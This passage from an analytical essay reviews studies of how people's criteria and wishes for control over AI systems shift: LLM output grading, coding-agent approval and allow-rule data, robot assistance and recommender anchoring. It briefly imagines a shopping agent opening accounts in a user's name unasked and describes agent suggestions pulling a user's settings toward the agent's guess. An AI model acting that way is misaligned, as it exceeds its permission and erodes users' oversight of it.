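The report card uses two rates. Coverage is the share of bad outputs that at least one check fails. The false failure rate, or FFR, is the share of good outputs that at least one check fails. Alignment combines them:

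alignment = 2 × coverage × (1 − FFR) / (coverage + (1 − FFR))

Suppose a developer grades 16 outputs and marks 6 bad and 10 good. The checks fail 4 of the 6 bad ones, so coverage is 0.67, and they wrongly fail 1 of the 10 good ones, so the FFR is 0.1. Alignment is 2 × 0.67 × 0.9 / (0.67 + 0.9), or about 0.77. (Shankar and colleagues call this the F1 score, but F1 would replace 1 − FFR with the share of failed outputs that really were bad, here 4 out of 5, and come to 0.73.)

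Now suppose the developer decides that two of the outputs graded bad, both of which the checks had failed, are acceptable after all. The checks now catch 2 of 4 bad outputs and wrongly fail 3 of 12 good ones. Coverage drops to 0.5, the FFR rises to 0.25, and alignment falls to 0.60, even though the checks and outputs haven't changed. Alignment is calculated as if the grades were correct, so the score doesn't show whether a check is bad or the developer has changed their mind.

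Shankar and colleagues first tested EvalGen against grades that two of them had assigned in advance. On 100 product descriptions, EvalGen's four checks caught 73% of the bad ones, while nine checks from SPADE, an earlier automatic system, caught 49%. Both sets of checks wrongly failed 39% of the good descriptions. This is fair evidence that the method helps when a person's standards don't change.

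### What nine developers did

The researchers then watched nine practitioners, recruited through a Twitter post, use the tool. All had built products with language models. They worked with outputs from GPT-3.5-Turbo, a model now several generations old, which had been told to pick out up to three well-known people or things from each of 100 tweets, without treating hashtags as names. Participants had up to 40 minutes and thought aloud as they worked. Six began by letting GPT-4 propose the criteria, one wrote a criterion first, and two began by grading outputs.

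Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they saw a new type of bad output. EvalGen didn't let them do this while grading, so they had to finish and start again. The same five reinterpreted existing criteria. For example, two participants at first failed any output that listed something other than a proper noun. After seeing how the outputs varied, they wanted to require only that most of the items be proper nouns. Participants also went back and changed earlier grades.

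Hashtags caused the most trouble. Some outputs kept the symbol, as in "#Nike", and others listed only "Nike". One participant wondered which of these the rule was supposed to forbid, and said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it." Two others disagreed. One didn't want Nike listed at all if it came from a hashtag, while the other wanted the name without the symbol. EvalGen gave both of them the same check, a program that looked for the "#" character. This suited only the second participant, and more grading could not have fixed it for the first, because every candidate check was based on the same misreading of the rule.

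One participant twice marked an output as bad without believing it was bad, to stay consistent with earlier grades. Because people may hide drift in this way, it can be larger than it appears from their grades. When Shankar and colleagues asked whether the checks matched their grades, the nine participants gave answers from 1 to 6 on a 7-point scale, with an average of 3.8.

### Late discoveries and lowered standards

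Shankar and colleagues call all these changes "criteria drift", but a criterion that someone discovers late differs from one that depends on which outputs they happened to see.

The hashtag rule looks like a late discovery about the task. A developer could have decided on the first day whether "Nike" counts when the tweet contains only "#Nike", if someone had raised the question. The two participants disagreed, but each would probably have given the same answer as they did here if they had graded a different model's outputs.

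The proper-noun rule seems to depend on the outputs. If the model had rarely made mistakes, the two participants would have had no reason to relax "all" to "most". They may have realised that "all" was stricter than they had meant. They may have learned that insisting on it would throw away useful outputs, much as the factory participants learned that a no-go area made trips longer. Or they may have lowered their standards to what the model could manage. The last possibility is worrying because people would then judge a worse model by a lower standard.

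Shankar and colleagues did not run a comparison that could separate these explanations. An experiment could do so by giving one group outputs from a strong model and another group outputs from a weak one, then asking both to grade the same third set. If people were only discovering their criteria late, the groups should end up agreeing. If their standards depended on the outputs they had seen, the group that started with the weak model should be more lenient.

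The paper argues that more time would not have settled the criteria, because participants were adapting them to the model's behaviour. It compares this with courts, where standards are never fully settled because new cases keep coming in. That may be right, but a study of nine people working for 40 minutes can't establish it, let alone show that it is "impossible" to determine criteria completely before judging outputs.

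### Criteria written before and after seeing answers

Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, asked people for criteria before and after they saw language models' answers, which shows more clearly what changed. They recruited five dietitians, five mathematics teachers and ten lay people who had used a dietitian or had help with their studies. For each of three requests, such as one for diet advice from a woman with Crohn's disease, participants read the request and spent about ten minutes writing criteria for a good answer. They then saw three answers from different language models and spent about fifteen minutes adding to or refining their criteria. Five language models went through the same two stages.

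The experts began with the substance of the answer. Dietitians set limits on added sugar and minimum amounts of protein, and teachers named the solution methods they expected. After seeing the answers, they wrote more about presentation and, in the teachers' case, about how to lead a student through a problem. These are some of the averages per person:

| Subject of the criteria | Written before | Added or refined after |
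|---|---|---|
| Dietitians: wording people can understand | 0 | 4.2 |
| Dietitians: visual formatting | 0 | 1.4 |
| Dietitians: asking follow-up questions | 2.6 | 0.6 |
| Teachers: visual formatting | 0 | 1.8 |
| Teachers: how to give hints | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| Teachers: putting questions to the student | 0.8 | 1.6 |

The rises are easier to interpret than the falls. Szymanski and colleagues suggest that some subjects came up less often because the answers narrowed people's attention. But the second column counts only new or reworded criteria, so a dietitian who had already asked for follow-up questions had no reason to list that criterion again. The rises could also be due to the extra time people had in the second stage, rather than to seeing the answers, because no group spent those fifteen minutes rereading the request alone.

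Individual criteria give better evidence that the answers themselves mattered. A dietitian ruled out the paleo diet and carb cycling after one of the answers recommended them. A teacher who saw an answer continue past the first hint wrote that the response "should stop at step 1" and leave the rest until the student had done that step. A criterion from one of the language models instead required the next steps in full. The human participants often based their criteria on what was wrong or missing in the answers, while the models mostly based theirs on what the answers already contained. These were 2024 models with minimal instructions, so newer ones might do better.

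In other respects the groups converged. Lay people had cared about headings and bullet points from the start, and the experts and models added them to their requirements after seeing well-organised answers. All three groups also began to favour step-by-step explanations and an encouraging tone when the answers they saw had them. After reading an answer that opened by saying a cereal was a poor choice, a dietitian wrote that answers should give their verdict "right away".

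The participants might have agreed because they all recognised good features, or because they all saw the same three answers and adopted whatever features those answers had. Szymanski and colleagues raise the second possibility themselves and compare it to overfitting, where a statistical model fits its training examples so closely that it does badly on new ones.

Shankar and colleagues want tools that let people revise their criteria as they grade outputs. Szymanski and colleagues instead want experts to write their criteria before they see any output, so that the output can't shape them, and to review outputs afterwards if there is money for it. Writing criteria first leaves a record of what people wanted beforehand, which makes later changes visible, and people can still add a rule about hints. Neither team tested whether writing criteria before seeing outputs leads to better judgements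 than revising them while grading.

### Whether questions would do instead

If a good interviewer could raise the same points, people could state their requirements before seeing any output. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 questioned people for five minutes about one of three subjects: which articles they would like to read, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, and what a valid email address looks like. It asked some people open questions, asked others yes-or-no questions, and gave a third group invented cases to judge. Other participants wrote out their preferences unaided or, for articles only, labelled existing examples. All 388 people then judged a new set of cases, and the researchers measured how well GPT-4 could predict those judgements from what each person had told it.

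Questioning participants worked better than having them write unaided in most comparisons, though many of the differences were not statistically significant. Participants also said the questions raised points they hadn't considered, especially about email addresses and stealing bread.

The people who wrote unaided overestimated how much they had covered. On a 7-point scale, they rated their coverage at 5.3 for articles and 5.4 for stealing bread, then lowered these ratings to 3.9 and 4.8 after seeing the test cases. One person wrote that an email address should end in .com or co.uk but later accepted "user@domain.edu", probably having left out university addresses by oversight.

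So people can discover some requirements without watching an agent work. But answering a question about an invented case is much like grading an output. A question from GPT-4 about whether an address with a plus sign should be acceptable gives the person an example to judge. People seem to need a concrete case, and it may not matter whether it comes from an agent at work or from an interviewer.

Li and colleagues also looked for signs that talking to GPT-4 had changed what people wanted. For each test case, they compared the share of people who said yes after GPT-4 questioned them with the share who said yes after writing unaided, and found no shift. This comparison could miss opposite changes that cancelled out. It also can't show whether the test cases changed anyone's mind, since both groups saw them.

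Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) are more pessimistic about questions. In *DiscoverLLM*, they argue that asking people what they want fails when they haven't yet formed the wish. They describe someone who wants a personal essay with a "unique tone" but can't say what kind. This person finds a very emotional draft too much and a toned-down draft too distant, and only then realises that they want something revealing but restrained.

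To train models for such situations, Kim and colleagues simulated users who each had a hidden tree of wishes, ranging from vague to specific, and could not ask for anything they had not yet discovered. The researchers then instructed two existing models to help these users work out what they wanted. Llama 3.1 mostly asked clarifying questions, and the share of wishes it uncovered in a drawing task, adjusted for difficulty, fell from 45.6% to 40.0%. Qwen3 offered concrete options instead, and its score in creative writing rose from 35.2% to 39.0%. This is weak evidence about people, because the researchers built the simulated users to be unable to answer vague questions. They also assumed that the wishes already existed, and they acknowledge that real users may form theirs during the conversation.

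They then tested three versions of Qwen3 with 75 people, who wrote stories, poems or essays. Of those who used the specially trained version, 84% rated the interaction at least 8 out of 10, compared with 80% for the ordinary version. If each version had 25 users, the difference is one person. The researchers also read the conversations and found a genuine reversal of preference in only 4 of the 75. People seem to add to their requests far more often than they reverse them, at least in short writing tasks.

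### From finished text to procedure

Nearly all this evidence concerns finished text, and the more recent studies mostly extend it to longer periods rather than to procedure. *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025) collected two waves of human ratings of AI-generated research ideas and fitted a statistical model to the first wave to represent the raters' standards at that time. As the title indicates, those standards changed. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), evaluators graded language models' answers over three rounds. They merged separate criteria into a few broad impressions and favoured long answers with many references, even when the references were doubtful. Judging more outputs can evidently make a person's criteria less distinct as well as clearer.

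Research on agents has begun to apply criteria to the steps of a task, but the judges are language models. In *When the Critic Falls Behind* (2026), a model is told to check an agent's run against a criterion, quote the step that breaks it, and ignore whether the run succeeded. Human judges might need the same instruction to ignore success, since a shopper who gets the right soap at a good price may not mind how the agent found it. In *DRACO* (2026), models write criteria after reading several runs, then drop those that wouldn't apply to other runs of the same task. This is one way to remove criteria that depend on a particular output. *When Users Change Their Minds* (2026) tests whether agents can keep up with users who change their intentions partway through a conversation, but the users are simulated and the changes are scripted.

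*Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) comes closer, because it follows human ratings of an agent that conducts live job interviews, a task whose quality depends heavily on procedure. But it examines how a firm might blame the agent for lower ratings that come from a new reviewer, not how one reviewer's criteria develop. None of these studies has people write down how they want a task done, watch an agent do it, and then write their criteria again.

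The teachers' criteria are the most relevant to procedure because some, such as when to stop after a hint and whether to question a student before pointing out the mistake, are procedural preferences, even though they concern text. There is also no obvious reason why people would discover requirements late only when judging text. If the shopping agent opens a store account in its user's name to get a discount, she may well add a rule against something she had never imagined it would do.

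The speed and amount of drift carry over less well to agents. A developer can grade a short output in seconds, reread it and compare it with others. An agent's run may take an hour and include steps its user never sees, so she will judge far fewer runs. If the agent opens an unwanted account on 5% of its shopping trips, someone who watches ten trips has only a 40% chance of seeing it happen (1 − 0.95¹⁰), whereas someone who grades 100 outputs with an equally common fault is almost certain to see it. The user is likely to consider a rare step like this sooner if she is asked a question in the style of Li and colleagues than if she waits to see it happen, although she won't learn from the question how annoying the store's emails are.

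## How wishes for control change over weeks of use

Someone can learn from a single run that her shopping agent opens store accounts without asking, but some changes in what she wants from it take weeks. If she first wanted a question before every purchase, by the third week she may trust the agent, have stopped reading its questions, or miss doing the shopping herself. Habituation, a weakening response to something as it becomes familiar, could also make her care less about how the agent works. Any of these could lead her to change the same setting, so it is hard to tell from the setting what she now wants.

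### Five weeks with a robot in the living room

For *Living with Robots* (2007), Koay, Syrdal and colleagues invited 12 people to a house at the University of Hertfordshire for eight sessions of about an hour over five weeks. In weeks 1, 2 and 5, a robot drove towards each person, who pressed a button when it had come close enough. In the sessions between, participants got used to the robot by steering it with the words "hotter" and "colder", or by watching television while it interrupted to serve them.

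Participants' preferred distance from the robot averaged 565 mm in week 1, 570 mm in week 2 and 514 mm in week 5. This decrease of about five centimetres only approached statistical significance (p < .066), and no comparison group spent those weeks without a robot. Participants at first kept a humanoid robot further away than a mechanical-looking one, but this gap was smaller by week 5.

In half of the approaches, pressing the button made the robot stop or turn away. In the other half, it only recorded the distance, and the robot kept coming until it was 120 mm away. Participants pressed at about the same distance in both cases, but their answers differed when they named the most comfortable of three activities. One activity was examining cups on a tray that the robot brought over. In week 5, five people chose it when they could stop the robot, and only one did when they could not.

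Koay and colleagues conclude that people wanted more control as they got used to the robot and preferred it to be less autonomous when something unexpected happened. The evidence is weak. The published totals imply that the week 1 figures were five and four, so the whole change comes from three people. The question was also about which activity felt comfortable, and the paper reports no measure of how anyone reacted to unexpected events. It is still plausible that people can get used to a robot being close but not to being unable to stop it.

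Five weeks may also be too short to show where preferences settle. *Long-term evaluation of a social robot in real homes* (2016) followed 70 robots placed in people's homes for up to six months, with questionnaires and interviews at six points. People's evaluations fell at first and rose later. The paper links the rise to the mere-exposure effect, the tendency to like things more as they become familiar. If evaluations follow that pattern, a study lasting a few weeks could end during the dip and report only the decline.

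However, evaluations of the robot don't measure how much control people want, and the average can rise even if nobody comes to like the robot more. In *Why Do They Refuse to Use My Robot?*, De Graaf, Ben Allouch and Van Dijk collected reasons for refusing or abandoning a robot, apparently from the same group of homes. If people who gave up on the robot also stopped filling in questionnaires, the later averages would come mostly from those who had liked it all along.

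### Letting the robot do the talking

In *How Does Delegation in Social Interaction Evolve Over Time?*, Hata, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2026) tracked how six blind people dealt with obstructions as they walked through a museum with a suitcase-shaped guide robot, once a week for three weeks. When people or objects blocked the way, participants could speak up, move the object, wait, or press a button that made the robot say "Excuse me, please move" or ask for help.

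The paper gives the share of interactions that each participant delegated to the robot. Combined with its figures for how often they acted on the robot's alerts, these percentages imply the following counts:

| Participant | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 0 of 4 | 4 of 7 | 1 of 8 |
| P2 | 5 of 6 | 7 of 8 | 25 of 27 |
| P3 | 6 of 7 | 6 of 6 | 8 of 8 |
| P4 | 4 of 4 | 7 of 7 | 8 of 8 |
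| P5 | 1 of 5 | 6 of 6 | 8 of 8 |
| P6 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 6 of 11 |

The average share delegated rose from 48% to 77%, but about four-fifths of the increase came from P5 and P6. Three participants delegated nearly everything from the start, and P1's share rose and then fell most of the way back.

Hata and colleagues report that participants increasingly delegated to the robot in noisy or crowded places and kept acting for themselves in quieter ones. This finding comes from the interviews, because the researchers didn't record noise levels alongside each choice. P1's account fits it best. In the first week, he said that he had always wanted to do the same things as sighted people and saw no need for the robot to speak for him. In the second week, he had it speak because the museum was loud and his voice "often didn't reach people". P6 gave a similar reason. P5 at first preferred to use his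 own voice when only two or three people were in the way, but later left all the talking to the robot, explaining that he had come to trust it.

P1's wish may not have changed. Someone who always wants to speak for himself unless people can't hear him would delegate nothing in a quiet week, a lot in a loud week, and little again when the noise died down. As with Aunt Mery and her raised foot, a preference with an unspoken condition can look like a change of mind. The second session also took place on another floor, and the obstacle changed each week, from a block of foam to a pair of suitcases to a baby stroller with a man beside it. P6's change had a simpler cause, since she was so used to asking people herself that in the first week she didn't think of using the robot.

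Participants also agreed more strongly each week that it was better for the robot to do the asking. This increase was statistically significant, but the interviewers reminded people of their earlier answers and asked whether their views had changed. That could have encouraged some participants to report a change and others to stay consistent.

Participants also gave up little control by letting the robot do the talking, because it made these requests only when someone pressed the button. Part of what they learned was when to leave the robot alone. P2 worked out that its small movements back and forth meant it was looking for a path, so she waited. P6 acted on 71% of the robot's alerts in the first week and 39% in the third, while P1's rate rose from 27% to 42%. A person can hand over one part of a task and take a more active role in another, so a single scale from "more control" to "less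 control" would describe these participants badly.

### Approving less and interrupting more

Coding agents provide far more data, though with less detail about each person. Claude Code, made by the AI company Anthropic, writes and runs software on a developer's computer. During the period that Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers, Claude Code asked permission for each action by default, but users could switch to automatic approval.

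People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in roughly 20% of them, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. But more experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for those with around 10 sessions. A turn is the stretch of work between the agent starting and stopping.

Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise, with beginners checking each action beforehand and experienced users letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, but the two figures are not independent. Someone who must approve every action can stop the agent by refusing permission, which doesn't count as an interruption. If she then turns the prompts off, she has to object mainly by interrupting, so the interruption rate can rise even if she objects as often as before. Anthropic also notes that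 experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input.

Claude, the model behind the product, sorted 500,000 interruptions by cause. In 32% of them, people supplied missing technical context or corrections, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. People wanted to take the next step themselves in 7% of cases and changed the requirements partway through in 5%. Most interruptions therefore seem to enforce or clarify a wish rather than revise it, although Claude might not have recognized when a user had only just thought of a correction.

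A second report, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), shows that people approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval. The post argues for replacing manual approval, so Anthropic had a reason to stress that people click through prompts. The 97% approval rate alone doesn't show that they do, because most of the commands were probably fine. Someone who read every prompt carefully and refused only the 3% that deserved it would have the same record.

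Reviewing a plan also takes a different kind of judgement from answering a permission prompt. A plan is in ordinary language, and when users reject one, they are often asking for a better one. A permission prompt may concern one shell command out of dozens and appear when the user is thinking about something else. Still, the gap is hard to explain if developers stop caring about how the agent works. Many seem to want a say in the approach but much less in each step.

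A survey of 203 developers who were using coding agents, reported in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), supports the same conclusion. The developers' most common reasons for stepping in were that the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%) or changed more than they had asked for (51%). Only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command. When asked where an agent should pause, 65% chose changes to critical or security-sensitive code and 57% chose ambiguous instructions.

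### Did they come to want less control?

At least four things other than a weaker wish for control could explain some or all of the rise in automatic approval from 20% to 40% as people gain experience.

Approval fatigue means that people give each request less attention as the requests pile up. Anthropic had a research vendor run a coding study with 1,053 paid testers, who didn't know it was about permission prompts. In each session, one prompt showed an obviously dangerous command in place of its original text. Testers refused it about 17% of the time early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

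A tester who misses a dangerous command at the fiftieth prompt presumably still considers such commands unacceptable, but she has stopped checking for them. If she later turns the prompts off, she may be admitting that she no longer reads them.

Fatigue can't explain all of these misses, because testers missed about five in six dangerous commands even at the start of a session. They were working in a test environment where nothing of theirs was at risk. Anthropic doesn't report whether the timing of the swap was random. If it wasn't, the testers who had seen 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the beginning.

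Wu and colleagues hypothesize that fatigue grows over a session, but leave testing this to later work. They found that developers who thought approval requests and other interruptions were more demanding to handle tended to agree more strongly that they sometimes approved code they didn't fully understand. The correlation is weak (0.22), and the causation could run in either direction.

Dropout could create the same rise without anyone changing their behaviour. Suppose 100 people start using an agent, and 20 turn on automatic approval in the first week and leave it on. If 50 of the other 80 tire of the constant prompts and stop using the agent, the share of users with automatic approval rises from 20% (20 of 100) to 40% (20 of 50).

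The invented numbers match the real ones, but we don't know how much dropout contributed to the real ones. Anthropic plots approval against the number of sessions, so only people who reached 750 sessions appear at that end of the curve. Their accounts were opened after 19 September 2025 and the report came out on 18 February 2026, so they averaged at least about five sessions a day. They are an unusual group even if nobody left unhappy. Wu and colleagues' survey has a similar gap because it included only current users of coding agents.

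The agent also improved while people were getting used to it. By her 750th session, a user was often working with a newer model than in her tenth. Inside Anthropic, the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. A developer who has always wanted to check work that is likely to be wrong would check less as the agent improved and her estimate of it rose, even though her wish stayed the same.

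Anthropic argues that better models can't explain everything, because the longest turns grew steadily from under 25 minutes to over 45, without jumping at each model release. That argument is reasonable for the longest turns, roughly one in a thousand, but it applies less to automatic approval. Gradual product improvements or a slow switch to new models could also have produced this steady growth.

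Finally, product defaults affect both early and later behavior. When manual approval was the default, many beginners who approved each action had not chosen to do so. Anthropic acknowledges that some of the later rise in automatic approval may come from people finding a setting they would have used from the first day. On 14 August 2026, the company made automatic approval, with an automated check for risky actions, the default for new sessions on several paid plans. Users who had set another default might see a one-time prompt inviting them to switch. Any increase after that date would therefore be very weak evidence of what users want.

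Even if these explanations are right, people probably do come to care less about approving routine commands. But we can't tell from the usage data how large that change is. To measure it, researchers would have to follow the same people without changing the agent or the defaults, and ask them what they want as well as record what they do.

### Why a setting is weak evidence of a wish

Even without changes in the product or its users, a setting can misrepresent what someone wants. In Claude Code, for example, a user who is tired of approving a command can write an allow-rule that lets similar commands run without a prompt. According to Anthropic, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written such a rule for shell commands by June 2026. In 5% of cases the rule allowed any command, and in another 43% it allowed anything run through a general-purpose programming language such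 as Python, which is nearly as broad.

So nearly everyone who wrote a rule gave the agent almost unlimited permission. It seems unlikely that so many meant to. A developer who only wants to stop approving the same test script could easily write a rule that allows all Python programs, because that is the shortest rule that stops the prompt. That rule would also allow anything else the agent might write in Python, including a program that deletes her files.

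A person's settings can also overstate how much control they exercise. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 63% of developers said they required approval or warnings before risky actions, but 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. The figure was still 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code. Someone who approves actions without looking closely might keep the prompts on because she likes having the option to refuse, feels that turning them off would be irresponsible, or has never opened the settings page.

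Greater concern didn't lead to closer checking either. Among developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% said they often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who reported none. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may hear about more incidents and face more prompts. The data are all self-reported and from a single point in time, and approving a familiar, harmless command without studying it can be sensible. Still, they show that a person's concerns, the settings they choose and the approvals they give can suggest different wishes about control.

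A laboratory study with a robot arm shows how much the starting position matters. Collier, Narayan and Admoni (2025), in *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy*, had 24 people pick up a bottle and a golf ball with a joystick. In shared autonomy, the machine blends the user's commands with its own:

executed command = (1 − α) × user's command + α × robot's command

At α = 0 the person does all the steering, and at α = 1 the robot sets the direction. Participants could change α at any time with a dial, which began each trial at 0.5.

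In 53.6% of the 192 trials, the average setting was at or near 0.5. Collier and colleagues accept that the starting value may have biased people, though many may have wanted an even split. In two-thirds of trials, people didn't move the dial during the task, possibly because they were already busy with the joystick. When two levels of assistance differed by 0.1, most people judged them equal, and they were right more often than wrong only when the difference reached 0.2. Choosing 0.6 rather than 0.5 may therefore not be evidence of a preference.

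The participants had practised with the dial and been told that speed didn't matter, so these were good conditions for expressing a preference. A developer in the middle of a project has less time to think about her settings.

### Keeping control when help works better

People's choices are more informative when they have tried the alternatives. In *Human-in-the-Loop Optimization of Shared Autonomy in Assistive Robotics* (Gopinath, Jain and Argall, 2016), 17 people adjusted how much a robot arm helped them after trying it with no help and then with minimum, medium and maximum help. Four had spinal cord injuries and 13 were uninjured. They used a joystick to reach for objects on a table, switching between modes because a joystick can't control all of the arm's movements at once.

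The amount of help depended on how confident the software was about which object the person was reaching for. Three numbers set the amount: the confidence at which help began, the confidence at which it stopped increasing, and the most help the robot could give. Suppose help begins at a confidence of 0.3 and reaches its maximum of 0.6 at a confidence of 0.7. At a confidence of 0.5, halfway between, the robot's share of the command is 0.3. Participants didn't need to know the numbers, because they could say "more" or "a little less" and an operator would change the settings. They tried again until they were satisfied, which took about ten minutes on average.

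Each person did this for two tasks, for 34 rounds in all. In 7 rounds, the customised setting was slower than maximum help by at least one standard error, and in 14 rounds it needed more mode switches. Gopinath and colleagues conclude that people were not always trying to save time or effort. Collier and colleagues later made the stronger claim that users chose suboptimal assistance even after experiencing the optimal version.

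The stronger version goes beyond the results. Maximum help was the highest preset level, but it was not shown to be best for each person, and in most rounds the customised setting was not clearly slower. With only three trials at each setting, chance would make the customised setting look slower by that margin in roughly six to nine of the 34 rounds, even if the two settings were equally fast. The 14 rounds with extra mode switches are only somewhat better evidence. In the first task, people also started from the medium level, so some may have stopped short of maximum for the same reason Slovic's gamblers adjusted their prices too little.

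The change between the two tasks is more convincing. Each person started the second round of adjustments from their own setting in the first. After the same hour of practice, uninjured participants reduced the help on average and then performed worse, while those with spinal cord injuries increased it and performed better. Both changes were statistically significant, though the injured group had only four people. Uninjured participants perhaps enjoyed steering, or overestimated how much they had improved. Those with injuries had more to gain from help, and may have been more tired.

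The uninjured group did not ask for more help, even though more was available and worked, so experience does not always make people want less control. Their choice makes more sense if people value control for its own sake. Collier and colleagues found that as α increased, people felt less as if the arm was obeying them, even though it took a shorter path to the object. They also describe an earlier study, Kim, Knudsen and colleagues' *How Autonomy Impacts Performance and Satisfaction*, in which people with spinal cord injuries used a robot arm for three weeks. Full autonomy took significantly less effort, but average satisfaction at the end was higher with manual control. That study was a small pilot, and like the others it concerns a device that stands in for a person's own arm, so developers may not feel the same attachment to approving shell commands.

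Some people want both control and help. In *Exploring Control Authority Preferences in Robotic Arm Assistance for Power Wheelchair Users*, participants liked having the robot move by itself as a backup but didn't want it engaged all the time. One preferred manual control for independence, but would use the computer if they "could not move that well or got sick". If this person chose autonomous control during a week of illness, a system might record a growing preference for it and keep helping after they had recovered. But their preference would not have changed, because it included from the start the circumstances in which they would want help.

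## When what a system shows pulls preferences toward itself

Collier and colleagues' dial started at 0.5, and people kept it near there in about half of the trials. A starting value influences people even more when it looks like advice. Suppose the shopping agent's settings page says "Ask me about items over $60 (suggested for you)". The shopper would have typed $30 into an empty box, but now she types $40. The agent's guess raised her answer by $10, but the saved setting doesn't show that.

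Psychologists call the $60 an anchor, a value that people see before making a judgement and that pulls their judgement toward it. Slovic's gamblers were anchored when they priced a bet by starting from the amount to win. Most research on anchors produced by software concerns recommender systems, which predict how much someone will like a film or a product and often show the prediction before asking for a rating. Almost all of this research is about people's preferences for items rather than for how a task is done.

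### Ratings that follow the prediction

Dan Cosley and colleagues at the University of Minnesota ran three experiments for *Is seeing believing?* (2003) on MovieLens, a film recommendation site. In one, members re-rated films they had rated before. They were highly consistent when the site showed no prediction, but when it showed a "prediction" one point above or below their old rating, they tended to move toward it. Some switched from a negative rating to a positive one or the reverse, according to innovations-report's *Good ratings gone bad* (2003), a press release about the work. Members also leaned toward skewed predictions for films they had never rated.

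Users were less happy with the site when its predictions were inaccurate, and Joseph Konstan, one of the group's leaders, concluded that a system that gives deliberately false predictions gains influence in the short term but loses trust. That loss of trust offers some protection against deliberate manipulation, but probably less against small, unintentional errors.

Some of these members may have half forgotten the films, so the prediction could have filled a gap in memory. Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2013) avoided this problem in *Do recommender systems manipulate consumer preferences?* by having people rate things they had just seen. Their earlier workshop paper, *Recommender Systems, Consumer Preferences, and Anchoring Effects*, describes the three experiments in detail.

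For the first, 206 people watched the same episode of a little-known situation comedy and rated it from 1 to 5 stars. Most of them also saw what the system supposedly thought they would give it, which was really an arbitrary 1.5 or 4.5. These were the average ratings:

| What viewers saw | Shown 1.5 | Shown 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction before the episode | 2.78 | 3.48 |
| Prediction after the episode | 2.88 | 3.43 |
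| Tentative prediction from a system "in its early stages", before the episode | 2.83 | 3.08 |

Viewers who saw no prediction gave the episode 3.22. The gap in the top row is 0.71 standard deviations, a medium-to-large effect.

The timing made no significant difference. People who saw the number after watching the whole episode shifted their ratings about as much as those who saw it first, so the number didn't have to affect the viewing to shift the ratings. It seems to have influenced people as they decided what to answer. The "preferences" in the article's title are ratings, and the number may have changed those without changing how much people enjoyed the episode. Nobody asked the viewers to rate it again later without showing them a number.

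Adomavicius and colleagues also conclude that the pull depends on how reliable the system seems, because the gap in the bottom row was not significant. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because the two gaps (0.70 stars in the top row and 0.25 in the bottom) differ by only about 1.3 standard errors, going by the published standard deviations. The workshop paper also gives the bottom effect as 0.16 standard deviations, but its means imply about 0.27. It is still plausible that people discount a tentative suggestion, and an agent's designers could easily test this.

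The second experiment used a working recommender to find each of 197 people a show they had not seen. Some people saw the system's real prediction of their rating, others saw it raised or lowered by 1.5 stars, and a control group saw no prediction. People who saw the raised prediction rated the show 0.40 stars above the real one on average, while those who saw the lowered prediction rated it 0.12 below (an effect of 0.53 standard deviations). Ratings averaged 0.13 stars above the real prediction among people who saw it unchanged, and 0.14 above in the control group.

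In the third experiment, 61 people rated jokes, 40 of which came with predicted ratings that were accurate or off by 0.5, 1 or 1.5 stars in either direction. Ratings moved by about 0.35 stars for every star the prediction was altered, compared with about 0.17 for the television shows in the second experiment. People rated at least 90 jokes in a sitting, and perhaps few of the jokes were worth careful thought.

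### How an echo becomes training data

A recommender's developers use each new rating both as data for later predictions and as a check on the prediction already made. Anchoring makes ratings less reliable for both purposes. In the joke experiment, when the displayed predictions were 1.5 stars too high, people's ratings were on average only 0.97 stars below them. Ratings of jokes shown without a prediction suggest that the gap would otherwise have been about 1.54 stars, so displaying the prediction hid more than a third of its error.

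The same thing can happen repeatedly to one setting. Suppose the shopper's agent shows her a suggested threshold every month and asks her to confirm or change it. She moves 35% of the way from her own figure toward the suggestion, as the joke raters did on average:

stated figure = own figure + 0.35 × (suggestion − own figure)

Her own figure is $30 and the agent first suggests $60, so she says 30 + 0.35 × 30 = $40.50. The agent then moves its suggestion halfway to her answer, to $50.25. What happens next depends on whether the pull wears off between months or her last answer becomes her own figure:

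| Month | Suggestion, if the pull wears off | Her answer | Suggestion, if the pull sticks | Her answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $60.00 | $40.50 | $60.00 | $40.50 |
| 2 | $50.25 | $37.09 | $50.25 | $43.91 |
| 3 | $43.67 | $34.78 | $47.08 | $45.02 |
| 4 | $39.23 | $33.23 | $46.05 | $45.38 |

If the pull wears off, the agent eventually gets back to $30, but more slowly than it would by asking with an empty box. If the pull sticks, the two figures meet at about $45.56. By the fourth month, the agent's error appears to be $6 if the pull wears off and 67 cents if it sticks. So the agent looks more accurate when it has moved her further from where she began.

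The formula is rough. If everyone moved 35% of the way toward whatever they saw, the standard deviation of joke ratings around accurate predictions should have fallen from 1.07 to about 0.70, but it fell only to 0.97. People may vary in how far they move, or their ratings may contain noise that seeing a prediction doesn't remove. The jokes without predictions also came at the end of the session, which makes the comparison less exact.

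Designers who know the size of the pull could in principle subtract it afterwards. *De-biasing user preference ratings in recommender systems* reports that this works badly, most likely because anchoring varies so much between users and items. For example, correcting the shopper's first answer of $40.50 for a pull of 35% gives $30. But if the pull on her was only 10%, her own figure was about $38, and the corrected figure is about $8 too low.

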